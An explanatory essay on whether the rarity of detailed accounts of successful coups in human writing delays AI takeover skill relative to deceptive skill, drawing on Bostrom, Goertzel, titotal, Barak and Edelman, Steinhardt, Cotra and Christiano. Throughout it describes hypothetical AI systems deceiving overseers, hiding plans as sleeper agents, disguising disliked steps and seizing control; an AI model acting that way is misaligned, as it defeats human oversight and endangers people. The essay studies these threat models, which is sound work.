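# Does the scarcity of successful power seizures in human writing limit what AI can learn about takeover?

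## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of human writing and then produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. Researchers call it an AI takeover when an AI system takes control away from the people who run it. The worry that this might happen one day is an old one, but it has become more concrete as AI systems have become more capable.

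The scarcity argument is that if models get good at whatever is common in their training text, AI should become good at deceiving well before it becomes good at taking over. Some people find partial comfort in this. The text models learn from is full of lying, flattery and fraud, but it has few detailed accounts of a successful power seizure. A power seizure means a person or group taking control of a state, an empire or something larger against the will of those who held it.

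### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers train a model in two main stages, the first of which is pretraining. The developer assembles a training corpus, the text from which the model first learns, such as web pages, books, computer code and forum threads. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would have got a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of words.

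The size of each adjustment depends on a penalty, which is −log p if the model gave the real next word a probability of p. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus. A kind of passage that fills a tenth of the corpus supplies about a tenth of the terms in that average. A kind that fills one ten-millionth supplies almost none, so a model can predict it very badly and still have a low average penalty.

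Much of the scarcity argument's plausibility comes from this arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, because a model may predict a rare passage well by using what it learned from common ones. This is called generalization, or doing well on tasks that differ from those seen in training.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model tries actions, such as writing an answer or a program, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates their judgments, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. When the score is based on people's judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Unlike pretraining, which can only draw on what somebody wrote down, reinforcement learning doesn't require a written example of the successful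 action, as long as the model occasionally tries that action and there is some way to score the result.

Both stages can build deceptive skill, the ability to make others believe something false and keep believing it. The corpus contains records of people deceiving one another, so a model that imitates it presumably picks up some of the ability and some of the tendency, as the essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* points out. The same essay adds that training on human judgments rewards a model for telling the judge what the judge wants to hear. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* emphasizes that the model already has "an entire library" of deceitful and manipulative behaviours, learned from many millions of examples, before training on human feedback begins. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists imitation of data as one source of deceptive tendencies, along with badly specified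 rewards and goals that generalize in ways the developer did not intend.

All of this is reasoning about how training works. It gives good grounds to think the model has the raw material for deception early, which is a weaker claim than saying the model deceives well.

### The scarcity argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. A language model becomes skilled at what its training corpus shows often and in detail.
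2. The corpus shows lying, persuasion and manipulation often and in detail.
3. The corpus holds few detailed accounts of successful, large-scale power seizures.
4. So models gain deceptive skill early and takeover skill late.

Takeover skill is the ability to plan and carry out a power seizure, as distinct from the wish to do so.

Step 1 has to support two conclusions. "Deceptive skill early" needs only the claim that frequent, detailed examples produce skill. "Takeover skill late" also needs the claim that a model without such examples stays unskilled. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, and in practice most of the disagreement is over the second. A child who hears English all day learns English, but that doesn't mean she can't solve a puzzle nobody has shown her.

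Step 3 depends on each of its qualifiers. Accounts of failed coups don't count against it, and neither do seizures that a chronicler covers in one sentence, or intrigues over a family firm. A critic can attack the step by finding more accounts that meet all the qualifiers, or by denying that the qualifiers matter (perhaps a well-described failed coup teaches as much as a successful one).

The conclusion also specifies an order but not the length of the gap. "Late" means later than deceptive skill. The gap could be one generation of models or ten, and if new models arrive quickly, even several generations could pass in a short time.

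No single text seems to set out all four steps together. The half about deception is common, as the essays above show. For the half about takeover, the closest is probably *The bullseye framework*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He expects advanced AI to have flaws, above all in tasks it was not built for, "like conquer the entire planet". He argues that training removes the flaws that hurt a system in its own field but leaves the others, just as Bobby Fischer kept his conspiracy theories because they never damaged his chess. He also argues that a lot of data is of little use if it is the wrong data. For example, no intelligence could work out general relativity from webcam footage of a falling apple, because the relevant effects don't show up in the frames.

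That last point is close to the scarcity argument, but titotal never says that takeover skill will lag because written accounts of takeover are rare. He argues from the difficulty of the task, the need for trial and error, and the advantages of specialised systems over general ones. The numbered version is therefore a reconstruction from parts, and the whole of it should not be attributed to any one author.

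### Why the order matters

Suppose the argument is right, and for some years there are AI systems that lie well but would be bad at seizing power. Whether this is good news depends on what those systems do during those years.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) describes a hopeful and a gloomy version of AI development. Alexander expects many intermediate generations between present systems and one that could destroy humanity on its own. In the hopeful version, people watch these systems fail, build up a stock of fixes, or become frightened enough to slow down. They may also get the systems' help in preparing defences. In the gloomy version, some of the intermediate systems are sleeper agents, which would show developers only the faults they couldn't hide. Alexander compares them to an American who secretly supports the Soviet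 Union. If he is clever, he joins the CIA and behaves like a patriot for years while he waits, instead of announcing his views or setting off a homemade bomb. Alexander leans towards the hopeful version.

The scarcity argument doesn't favor either of the two, and its parts have opposite implications for safety. If AI systems learn takeover skills late, people have more time to act, but if the systems learn to deceive early, people are less likely to notice what they need to act on. Anyone reassured by the argument must also assume that systems that want to take over but have little skill at it will try anyway and get caught.

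That premise has some merit. titotal thinks that a hostile system may rebel too soon because it expects a stronger rival to overtake it. One commenter on his essay objected that this would not help people. If a system gambles on a 10% chance of success because it rightly expects to be overtaken, then either the coming rivals are also hostile and people have almost no time to use the warning, or the rivals are friendly and people would have been safe anyway. This objection assumes that the system forecasts well, but judging one's own odds is a large part of planning a power seizure, and a system that is bad at such planning may well not know that it is. If the scarcity argument is right, rash attempts seem more likely than they would if takeover skill arrived all at once. The argument doesn't support a much stronger claim, because a system can also avoid the mistake by simply waiting.

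People may learn little even from an attempt they catch. Alexander imagines a cake-making robot that goes badly wrong, after which everyone concludes that the others must be fine because they are doing such a good job.

### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

The question of what comes first is older than language models, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines decades in which more intelligent machines prove safer. Smarter cars crash less, and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. Engineers conclude that greater intelligence makes machines safer, test a promising general AI in a closed environment, see only good behaviour, and let it out. This is true up to a certain level of intelligence and then fails. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes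 without warning once it is strong enough and pursues its own goals.

In the most obvious kind of treacherous turn, an AI deliberately behaves well so that it can survive and build strength. Bostrom warns against reading the idea only that way. An AI might accept its own shutdown, or even malfunction in a reassuring way, if it calculated that this would lead the engineers to trust a successor with the same goals. An AI might also begin without any pretence. One whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money at first, because those are the only means it has. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably, and it hides that plan until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it.

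Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on a system called OpenCog, thought that this picture misjudged how hard it is to lie. His article *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) defends what he calls the Value Learning Thesis, which his post *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015) already refers back to. In the version on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the thesis applies to a system whose intelligence grows from below the human level up to it. If people teach the system human values with reasonable consistency, through real interactions, and it has little computing power to spare beyond what its teachers' requests demand, then it will very probably come to hold those values genuinely.

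His reason is that human values are complicated, so a learner with scant resources will find it simpler to have them than to simulate them while holding different ones. Lies that depend on each other quickly become hard to maintain. He notes that people who live in a foreign culture for a long time very often end up adopting it sincerely.

Later writers turned this into a rival prediction, the sordid stumble, in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it learns to fake good ones, because its first lies are unskilled. People catch the lies, and the developers go back to work. The reference page *Treacherous Turn*, on the AI Alignment Forum, lists some of the questions that decide between the two outcomes, including how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and how easily training produces robust abilities compared with robust alignment (the AI having the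 goals its makers intended).

The scarcity argument and Goertzel's sordid stumble both imply a period in which AI is bad at something dangerous, but they differ on what that is. Goertzel expects AI to become good at deception late, so its clumsy lies would be the warning. The scarcity argument implies that AI will deceive well early on, so any warning would have to come from clumsy attempts at takeover.

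Language models fit Goertzel's conditions poorly. His learner acquires its values from human teachers as it develops, with barely enough computing power to keep pace. A language model is trained on an enormous record of human conduct, including lies, before anyone tries to give it values. Goertzel allows that his thesis may hold for some designs but not others.

Part of his point still holds. Most lies in writing are short, such as a false alibi, a forged letter or a sales pitch. Keeping up a false set of values for years, under inspection, is a long-horizon task, meaning that it takes many dependent steps and its success shows only at or near the end. Alexander remarks that few people can do it. The definition of deceptive skill includes keeping others deceived, and models may learn brief deception early and sustained deception much later. A treacherous turn by deliberate concealment needs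 sustained deception. If full inside accounts of years-long deception are also scarce, the scarcity argument would apply to its own second step.

### Wanting, planning and carrying out

Discussions of AI takeover tend to conflate wanting to take over, planning a takeover, and carrying it out. Here, a system "wants" to take over if its choices reliably steer towards control when a chance arises, whether or not it has feelings. Planning means working out a course of action that would succeed against people who resist. Carrying out the plan means completing its steps, with whatever money, machines, access and helpers they require, and repairing the plan as parts of it fail.

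titotal separates wanting from being able in a small grid. A system with neither the motive nor the ability is a flawed tool. One with the ability alone is what he calls a friendly superman. One with both means extinction or enslavement. The remaining cell, motive without ability, is the "warning shot": the system attacks, loses, and leaves people better informed and better defended. He expects AI to stay in the flawed-tool and warning-shot cells for a very long time.

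The grid is useful, but "able" should be split further, into able to plan a takeover and able to carry one out. A historian could draft a sound plan for a coup but have no regiment to carry it out, and a colonel with a regiment might have no idea what to do on the second day. Planning is plausibly easier to learn from text than execution, because execution relies more on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and seldom or never write down. Execution also depends on resources, which are separate from skill.

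Wanting to take over, planning a takeover and carrying it out affect one another. titotal observes that weaker systems might be less inclined to take over because they can see that they would lose. In Bostrom's example of the electrodes, the dangerous aim appears only after the system discovers a way to achieve it. Still, evidence about one of the three is poor evidence about the others. A chatbot that says it wants power gives no evidence that it could get any, and an agent that breaks into a server has carried out one small step of a possible takeover but may have no plan for the rest.

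The scarcity argument is about skill, so it applies to planning a takeover and carrying it out. Human writing may well also affect a model's wish to take over, because it includes many stories in which machines rebel, but a model could absorb that wish from the stories without learning a workable method.

### Three positions and what divides them

Those who accept the scarcity argument expect models to become good at deception well before they become competent at takeover. One of the two main replies is that a model can learn to plan a takeover by combining other writing, such as military history, management, politics and computer security, without a complete account of a successful seizure. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has made a similar argument about planning in general. The other reply is that reinforcement learning on long tasks could produce the skill through practice,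 whatever the training text contains.

Three questions of fact divide these positions:

- **What does the record contain?** If detailed accounts of successful seizures turn out to be plentiful, step 3 is false and the other two questions lose most of their interest.
- **How does skill depend on frequency?** If a model needs thousands of examples of a task, scarcity holds it back. If a few dozen will do, step 3 can be true and make no difference.
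- **Does strategic skill transfer?** Developers will train models to run projects, negotiate and win long contests, because those abilities are worth money. If such abilities carry over to seizing power, both replies gain a great deal. If they don't, a model would need practice at something much closer to takeover itself, and realistic practice of that kind is hard to arrange.

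## The case that rare examples will hold back takeover skill

People get good at most difficult things by trying them, seeing what happens and trying again. The best case for the scarcity argument is based on this, since a learner can practice lying this way many times but has almost no chances to practice seizing power.

A typical lie takes a sentence or two. The liar usually knows within minutes whether the other person believed it and, if not, can often tell why. People also write down many lies along with their results, in novels, court transcripts, advice columns and accounts of fraud. Pretraining data therefore contains many varied examples in which a lie and its result appear close together.

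A power seizure may take months or years, and each step depends on the ones before it. The plotters hide much of what they do. They make hundreds of decisions but see only one final result. If a coup fails, they may never learn which decision caused the failure, and few of them get to try again. Readers have the same problem, because a chronicle may record that the palace guard changed sides without explaining whether the guards would have done so without the plotters' efforts.

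Even an excellent learner would gain little from so few cases when the cause of each outcome is this unclear, so this version of the argument doesn't need the crude assumption that models can only copy.

### When experience makes people expert

Research on human experts gives this idea some support. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to settle when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under extreme time pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgments go wrong. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions.

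The surroundings have to be regular, with a stable relationship between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive. Stock pickers don't, because any public cue that predicted a share price would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein also consider long-term political forecasting hopeless. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

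Lying meets both conditions fairly well, but seizing power is harder to place. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as regular enough to learn, because good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing a win. The first night of a coup is a lot like warfare, but the two years after it are more like political forecasting. Practice is clearly missing, since hardly anyone attempts a second coup, while a poker player plays thousands of hands and sees how each one turns out.

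This carries over to AI only in part. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the judgment that comes to mind at once, but a planner can also reason slowly. Engineers, for example, have built new kinds of bridges by calculating the loads. Kahneman and Klein also report that simple formulas beat human experts when the cues are weak, because a formula can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. A machine might therefore learn more than a person could from the same poor record, although such formulas have limited accuracy.

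These points weaken the scarcity argument but don't refute it. A planner who reasons slowly about a coup still has to guess how soldiers and officials will behave, and needs something to check those guesses against.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion, though their argument doesn't depend on how often takeovers appear in the training data. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking, but doubt that it will gain much of an edge in long-term strategy.

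On this view, whether a goal is short-term or long-term depends largely on how people can judge the work. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even if the bridge stands for a century, because people can test the design before anyone builds it. A company's ten-year strategy is a long-term goal because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world would be an extreme long-term goal, which might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories that nobody notices.

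Barak and Edelman think people would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and only AIs with long-term goals were powerful in several key fields. They include the second condition because a rogue system would face people equipped with very capable AI with short-term goals, which could, for example, help them write software that is much harder to break into.

Barak and Edelman make six numbered claims against the stronger hypothesis. Claim 1 is that skill at processing information brings smaller returns as the time horizon gets longer. Elaborate computer models beat simple rules at forecasting the weather a few days ahead, but the advantage fades with distance until the models do no better than a rough average. Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to behave similarly, since they involve so many people who are hard to predict. Planning with long branching trees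 of moves and countermoves works much less well in the world than in chess, where the rules never change, because events keep departing from the tree.

Claim 4 concerns reinforcement learning. Suppose a system gets its reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − q)^H. If q is 5%, the system finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time, a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time, and a 200-step task about once in 28,000 tries. A system that always fails learns almost nothing from trying. Chess programs can get around this by going back to an earlier position and trying a different move, but nobody can return a country to an earlier state to retry a takeover.

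Claim 5 is that developers will therefore train some powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. Barak and Edelman add that such systems may not learn enough on the job to make up for this. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, while a future model will train on a trillion or so. They equate the trillion tokens to 5 million years of reading. The correct figure is 500,000 years, but the error doesn't change their point.

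The other claims have less to do with skill. Claim 2 is that people may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Claim 3 is that data and computing power may limit how far a system can improve itself. Claim 6, which is about wanting to take over, is that training on a short-term objective won't reliably produce a long-term goal unless the two are connected.

Claim 1 goes further than the scarcity argument, which implies only a delay in AI learning takeover skill. If long-range strategy is hopeless for everyone, even a large number of honest memoirs by coup leaders wouldn't help, and both people and AI would face a limit on how skilled they could become.

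Readers disputed the ceiling on several grounds. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos theory applies to systems that settle into a fixed statistical pattern, while technology and resources have long kept growing without settling. Barak replied that a fairly simple rule best captures the predictable part and that the rest is noise in the long run.

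His answer is about prediction, but a plotter may only need to predict far enough ahead to take the next step and then look again. Pilots flying from London to New York correct for each gust as it comes rather than forecasting them all. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a superintelligent system with no advantage in complex long plans would choose short plans where it has one, such as breaking into computer networks and spreading its own code. A reader of Barak and Edelman's blog added that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so the two would have to rule out all of them.

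These objections seem strong against the idea of a permanent ceiling. They are weaker against Claim 4, because a system that can carry out each short step still has to learn which sequences of steps work. But the essay dates from 2022, and AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could then.

### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support Claim 1 with data on people. For decades the Swedish military tested nearly all young men at about age 18 and gave each a cognitive score from 1 to 9. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched these scores to the men's later occupations. The table gives average scores for some of these occupations, including a leadership score that Barak and Edelman leave out. The third column shows how many standard deviations the cognitive score is above the average man's (about one man in six is more than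 one standard deviation above average).

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
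| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large firms, who earn about three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast, accurate processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average, but they clearly don't.

The same figures also support a different reading. The cognitive score rises with firm size among CEOs, and among politicians it rises from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, then to mayors and members of parliament. Dal Bó and colleagues take this as evidence that Swedish politics selects able people, and they found that politicians outscore their own brothers. Large-firm CEOs also have the highest leadership score of any group in the table. Psychologists gave that score after an interview, based on social maturity, energy,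 intensity and emotional stability.

One LessWrong commenter explained how cognitive ability could matter a lot in a job even if the people who hold it have only modestly high ability on average. If the job also depends on other qualities, selecting for those pulls the average down. Suppose success depends equally on cognitive ability and one unrelated quality, such as charm. People who are 3 standard deviations above average on the combination will average only about 2.1 on each. With twelve equally important qualities, the figure falls to about 0.87. That is almost exactly the large-firm CEOs' average, even though cognitive ability matters as much as any other quality in this example.

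Another study of the Swedish records, *Are CEOs born leaders?* by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, fits this explanation. It used data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom had run companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. For every head of a large company, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination than that median but never got such a job during the seven years of the study. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues raised the possibility that some of these managers didn't want one.

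So the table mostly shows how firms and voters select leaders. It can't show what a leader with far greater ability would achieve, partly because hardly any such people exist and partly because the test gives everyone in the top 4% the same score of 9. The best evidence for Barak and Edelman is Adams and colleagues' finding that the three traits explain even less about how a CEO's firm behaves and performs than about the CEO's own career. But this finding is hard to interpret, since firms try to hire CEOs who suit them, which can hide the effect of talent. Running an established company is also very different from seizing a state.

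### Acting a part

Another view is that a model with few good examples would imitate the bad ones. One forum poster argued that human writing about takeover should influence whether a language-model agent attempts one, just as writing about communism would influence whether it became a communist. The poster also suggested, less confidently, that a model may learn to play a character who does something instead of learning to do it, and so stay limited to the ideas it has read.

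One commenter replied that an AI that tried to take over "for training-data reasons" would be playing a shallow role. The commenter thought such an attempt would be inconvenient but probably not catastrophic, because the AI wouldn't invent new methods or use its full ability. The commenter worried much more about an AI that worked out for itself that power would help it reach its goals, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

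If this is right, scarcity offers more protection than the numbered argument implies. The stories that gave a model the idea of rebelling would also supply its methods, and novelists choose methods that make a good plot. But the commenter offered no experiment to support this view, which assumes that playing a role limits the abilities a model uses. Unlike an actor playing a surgeon, who never studied surgery, a model playing a hacker may be able to hack because it learned to program from other text. The rest of its training would determine how well it did whatever the role led it to attempt. The shallow-role view is therefore most convincing for the parts of a takeover that a model learns only from stories.

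Planning may be one of those parts. A participant in another forum thread relayed the argument that language-model agents are especially weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. If so, the first agents able to threaten humanity might be worse at planning than at other things, and might plan less.

This fits the scarcity argument, since people publish finished plans far more often than they record how they fixed them. It also fits a simpler explanation, that small errors add up over many steps whatever the training text contains. In that case, planning would improve as developers trained models on longer tasks, even without more writing about coups.

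### Misjudging the odds

A planner with few examples will also find it hard to judge whether a plan would work. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get ample feedback on short-term tasks and then feel just as confident about long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. They add that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so people become too confident when flimsy evidence is repeated. An AI that had succeeded at thousands of short tasks and had read many retellings of the same few coups could become overconfident in the same way, if its errors resemble people's. It could also be too pessimistic and judge every plan hopeless.

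When some AIs are too confident and others too cautious, the confident ones act first. titotal, who expects failed attacks to serve as warnings, built a toy model of this. A thousand hostile AIs each guess how many years of preparation they need to have a good chance of winning, say 80%. The right answer is ten years, and their guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. Each AI attacks once it has prepared for as long as it guessed. Most of the guesses are reasonable, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest one. In titotal's simulations, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, roughly six years too early.

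The effect shrinks when there are fewer AIs. With ten, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years. With three, there is a one-in-eight chance that none attacks early, because each has an even chance of guessing ten years or more.

titotal also tried a version in which developers release better AIs over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the guesses falls from three years to one. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. The AIs did better only in a much slower version, which ran for 50 years and started with a required preparation time of 100 years. There even the rash early systems planned for so long that later, more accurate ones overtook them. When titotal cut the starting figure to 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

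An AI could allow for its own uncertainty and wait until it was almost sure to win. But titotal doubts that every AI would be so careful, since waiting also gives people more time to discover the plot.

The model also assumes that the AIs' errors are independent, which is doubtful for systems trained on much the same text. If each AI's error is partly its own and partly shared by all the AIs, and the overall standard deviation stays at two years, the earliest guess averages 10 − 2m√(1 − ρ) years. Here ρ is the correlation between any two AIs' errors, and m is about 3.24 for a thousand AIs and 1.54 for ten.

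| Correlation between errors | Average first attack, 1,000 AIs | Average first attack, 10 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.9 | 7.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |

(These are averages, so the top row is slightly lower than titotal's most common values.) At a correlation of 0.9, most of the effect disappears. There is also about a one-in-seven chance that none of the thousand AIs attacks before year ten, which would be practically impossible if their errors were independent.

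Nobody knows what the real correlation would be. titotal expects thousands of very different AIs, trained in very different conditions, which would keep it low. If they were copies of a single model, it would be close to one. Scarcity is a reason to expect a high correlation, because if the world has only a few good accounts of successful seizures, every developer's corpus will contain the same few, and the AIs would tend to be wrong in the same direction. They would attack early and at about the same time if they were all overconfident, while if they were all too cautious, there would be no early failures to warn anyone.

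## The case that takeover planning can be put together from other writing

According to the first main reply to the scarcity argument, the shortage of detailed accounts of coups matters little because a model can learn the skills involved separately and combine them. Plotters mostly do things that other people do every day for ordinary reasons. Managers run large organizations, diplomats build alliances and armies move supplies, and all of them write about it at length. The scarcity argument, by contrast, assumes that a model learns how to seize power mainly from accounts of people seizing power.

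### Six skills and where people write about them

Planning a power seizure takes at least six skills, none of them specific to seizing power. The table lists some kinds of writing from which a model could learn each skill, and how clearly that writing shows what worked.

| Skill | Where people write about it | How clearly the writing shows what worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reading rivals' intentions | Novels, poker books, diplomats' memoirs | Clearly in poker, less so in diplomacy, where both sides may misreport what they meant |
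| Forming alliances | Histories of coalition governments, accounts of mergers | Fairly clearly, though the public often knows who joined but not why |
| Managing organizations | Management textbooks, company histories, public inquiries | Fairly clearly, though authors often mistake luck for good management |
| Timing | Military history, accounts of elections and financial crises | Poorly, because nobody sees what would have happened a month later |
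| Logistics | Supply manuals, engineering handbooks, project records | Very clearly, because the goods either arrive or don't |
| Secrecy | Spies' memoirs, trial records, reports on security breaches | Poorly, because the best-kept secrets leave no account |

Four of the six parts of the task look well covered. Timing and secrecy are harder to learn from writing, for much the same reasons that coups are hard to learn from. So dividing the task up reduces the gap in the written record but doesn't eliminate it.

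Developers also have commercial reasons to train most of these skills directly. A commenter replying to titotal's comparison of AI with Bobby Fischer wrote that people will want AI that can plan strategy, persuade, do engineering, handle computer security and run large organizations. The commenter argued that controlling people overlaps far more with running a multinational than playing chess does with holding true beliefs about conspiracies.

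This is a good answer to the Fischer analogy, but it relies on a judgment of similarity, which nobody in the exchange measured. A multinational also relies on courts to enforce its contracts and police to protect its property, and during a power seizure nobody can be sure whose orders the courts and police will follow.

Another commenter objected that people also train in all these fields and nobody masters every one. If the eight abilities the first commenter had listed were unrelated, the chance that one person beat 99.9% of others at all eight would be one in a trillion trillion. If they always rose and fell together, it would be one in a thousand. The first commenter expected them to rise together in general-purpose AI, since GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in almost every area. The objector compared that to a child growing from age ten to twenty, who also improves at everything but still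 ends up a specialist.

The calculation changes if AIs are better than people on average. Suppose they varied as much as people do but averaged 6 standard deviations higher on each ability. A randomly chosen AI would then have nearly a 99% chance of beating 99.9% of people at all eight, even if the abilities were unrelated. The objector accepted that AI might overtake everyone in this way. The remaining disagreement was about rivals, because an AI trying to take control would also face other AIs, many of them specialists.

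### Learning to plan by predicting text

A model with all six skills would still have to turn them into a plan. Steinhardt argued in 2023 that models learn to plan even if developers train them only to predict the next word. He bases this on a general rule that any ability that would lower a model's prediction penalty will probably appear as models get larger and learn from more data, even if current models show little sign of it.

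Planning would lower the penalty for two reasons. People plan as they write, even if only how to finish the sentence, and someone who is teaching or persuading wants to have an effect outside the text. People also write about other people's plans. Novels and histories follow people who pursue goals over many years, and a model can predict the next chapter better if it can work out what those people will try next.

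Accounts of coups are a tiny part of the pretraining corpus, but people's plans shape a large part of it. If planning is one general ability, a model improves at it throughout pretraining and could apply it to coups even though it has read about few of them.

Steinhardt's evidence for this was modest. Researchers had found that Codex, a model that writes computer code, could imitate a standard method for improving a strategy step by step. Models also solved some reasoning problems better when they wrote out the intermediate steps. Both results involved short plans for well-defined problems, and Steinhardt called the ability basic. He also allowed that the penalty might stop falling before more advanced planning appeared, or that other abilities might lower it instead.

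Predicting a plan in a text is also different from making one that works. The robbery in a thriller succeeds because the novelist decided it would, so a model that continues the story well has learned what readers find plausible. Histories are a better guide to what works, although historians choose which steps to mention after they know the outcome.

Steinhardt describes ways developers can narrow this gap. With reinforcement learning, they can score a whole answer instead of a single word. They can also have a model write several solutions to a problem, keep those that reach the right answer, and train the model on them. It then learns to predict text chosen because it worked. But both methods need a way to score the result, which is much easier for a maths problem than for an alliance.

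His account of deception fits the scarcity argument even less well. He thinks pretraining text contains plenty of flattery and other mild deception but comparatively little about how to deceive someone outright, such as how to work out what they already know or which sources they might check. He expects models to learn more of this from data on the people who rate their answers. If he is right, step 2 of the scarcity argument is too strong, and general planning might not lag behind serious deception.

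### Long plans made of short steps

Readers of Barak and Edelman's essay debated a related question, whether training on short tasks can produce long-term skill. One of them, who said they had done four years of experimental work at OpenAI, pointed out that models trained to predict the next word had already learned a good deal about how the world changes over longer periods, and so could make reasonable judgments about which actions would have a desired effect later.

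The same commenter suspected that most elaborate strategies consist of short mental steps applied to a question about the distant future. Someone drawing up a ten-year plan still reasons from one point to the next, and can spot many of the mistakes the same afternoon. But the commenter was unsure whether forming new concepts or understanding a subject deeply takes longer stretches of work.

Another reader replied that long-term predictions about complex real systems will always be "data-starved". This reply applies the scarcity argument to facts about the world instead of examples of a skill.

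However, some of the missing data may exist outside published writing. Another commenter estimated that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, and that an AI in charge of Amazon could take in roughly 30 million times as much information directly from the company's records. An AI working inside an organization could learn how the organization behaves even if no one had written a book about it.

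This commenter also asked what happens if a human chief executive relies on many AI systems that each do short tasks. Either the executive's limited reading speed holds the company back, or the systems' combined analysis determines the strategy and the executive adds nothing. In the second case, people have built a long-term planner from systems that each do short tasks, and no single model in it would need to have learned long-term strategy from text.

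Edelman, speaking for himself and not for Barak, partly conceded this point. He wrote that it is very hard to find good evidence on how much intelligence helps with long-term planning in complex systems, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the essay's thesis.

One reply in defence of the essay predicted that an AI working alone for long periods would make progress in small steps that people could follow, as a self-driving car would cross the United States one leg at a time. This largely agrees with the critics about how long plans work. It is also somewhat reassuring, because people could notice a dangerous plan while it was under way. The commenter who had worked at OpenAI thought this likely too, but warned that if developers penalize the steps they dislike while still rewarding success, the AI may learn to disguise what it is doing.

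### A planner trained for other work

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in 2022 by the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes an AI that becomes able to take over without any training aimed at takeover. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model named Alex on a wide range of hard tasks, such as software development, novel-writing, games and forecasting, and scores the results with human feedback and other performance measures. Alex becomes what Cotra calls a "generally competent creative planner", which understands the world well enough to handle new problems and can make creative plans for long-term goals.

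Magma wants these abilities because it hopes to automate scientific research. In the story, many copies of Alex transform science and technology so quickly that people lose track of what the copies are doing. Taking control then becomes the best way for Alex to get high scores or achieve whatever other goals it has, and it plans the takeover with the same ability that made it a good scientist.

The story shows how the reply could be true, but it isn't evidence that it is. Cotra assumes Alex's general competence and says she won't defend the assumption that this kind of training can produce it. Alex learns from practice as well as text, so the example also supports the second main reply. Cotra expects AI development to be more specialized than this, with different models doing different parts of the work, in which case no single system might ever have all the skills for a takeover.

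### When AI already does the important work

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) describes a world in which an AI would not have to do roughly what human plotters do. The discussion so far has assumed that it would. By the time anything goes badly wrong in his scenario, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most computer code, make most financial trades, handle complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. People find this world hard to understand, so they rely on AI to watch other AI and even to enforce the law.

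Christiano thinks these systems would probably succeed if they all wanted to remove people from power. He doesn't regard this as the controversial part, because he expects AI to become capable of it even in futures that go well. The important question is whether the systems would want to do it.

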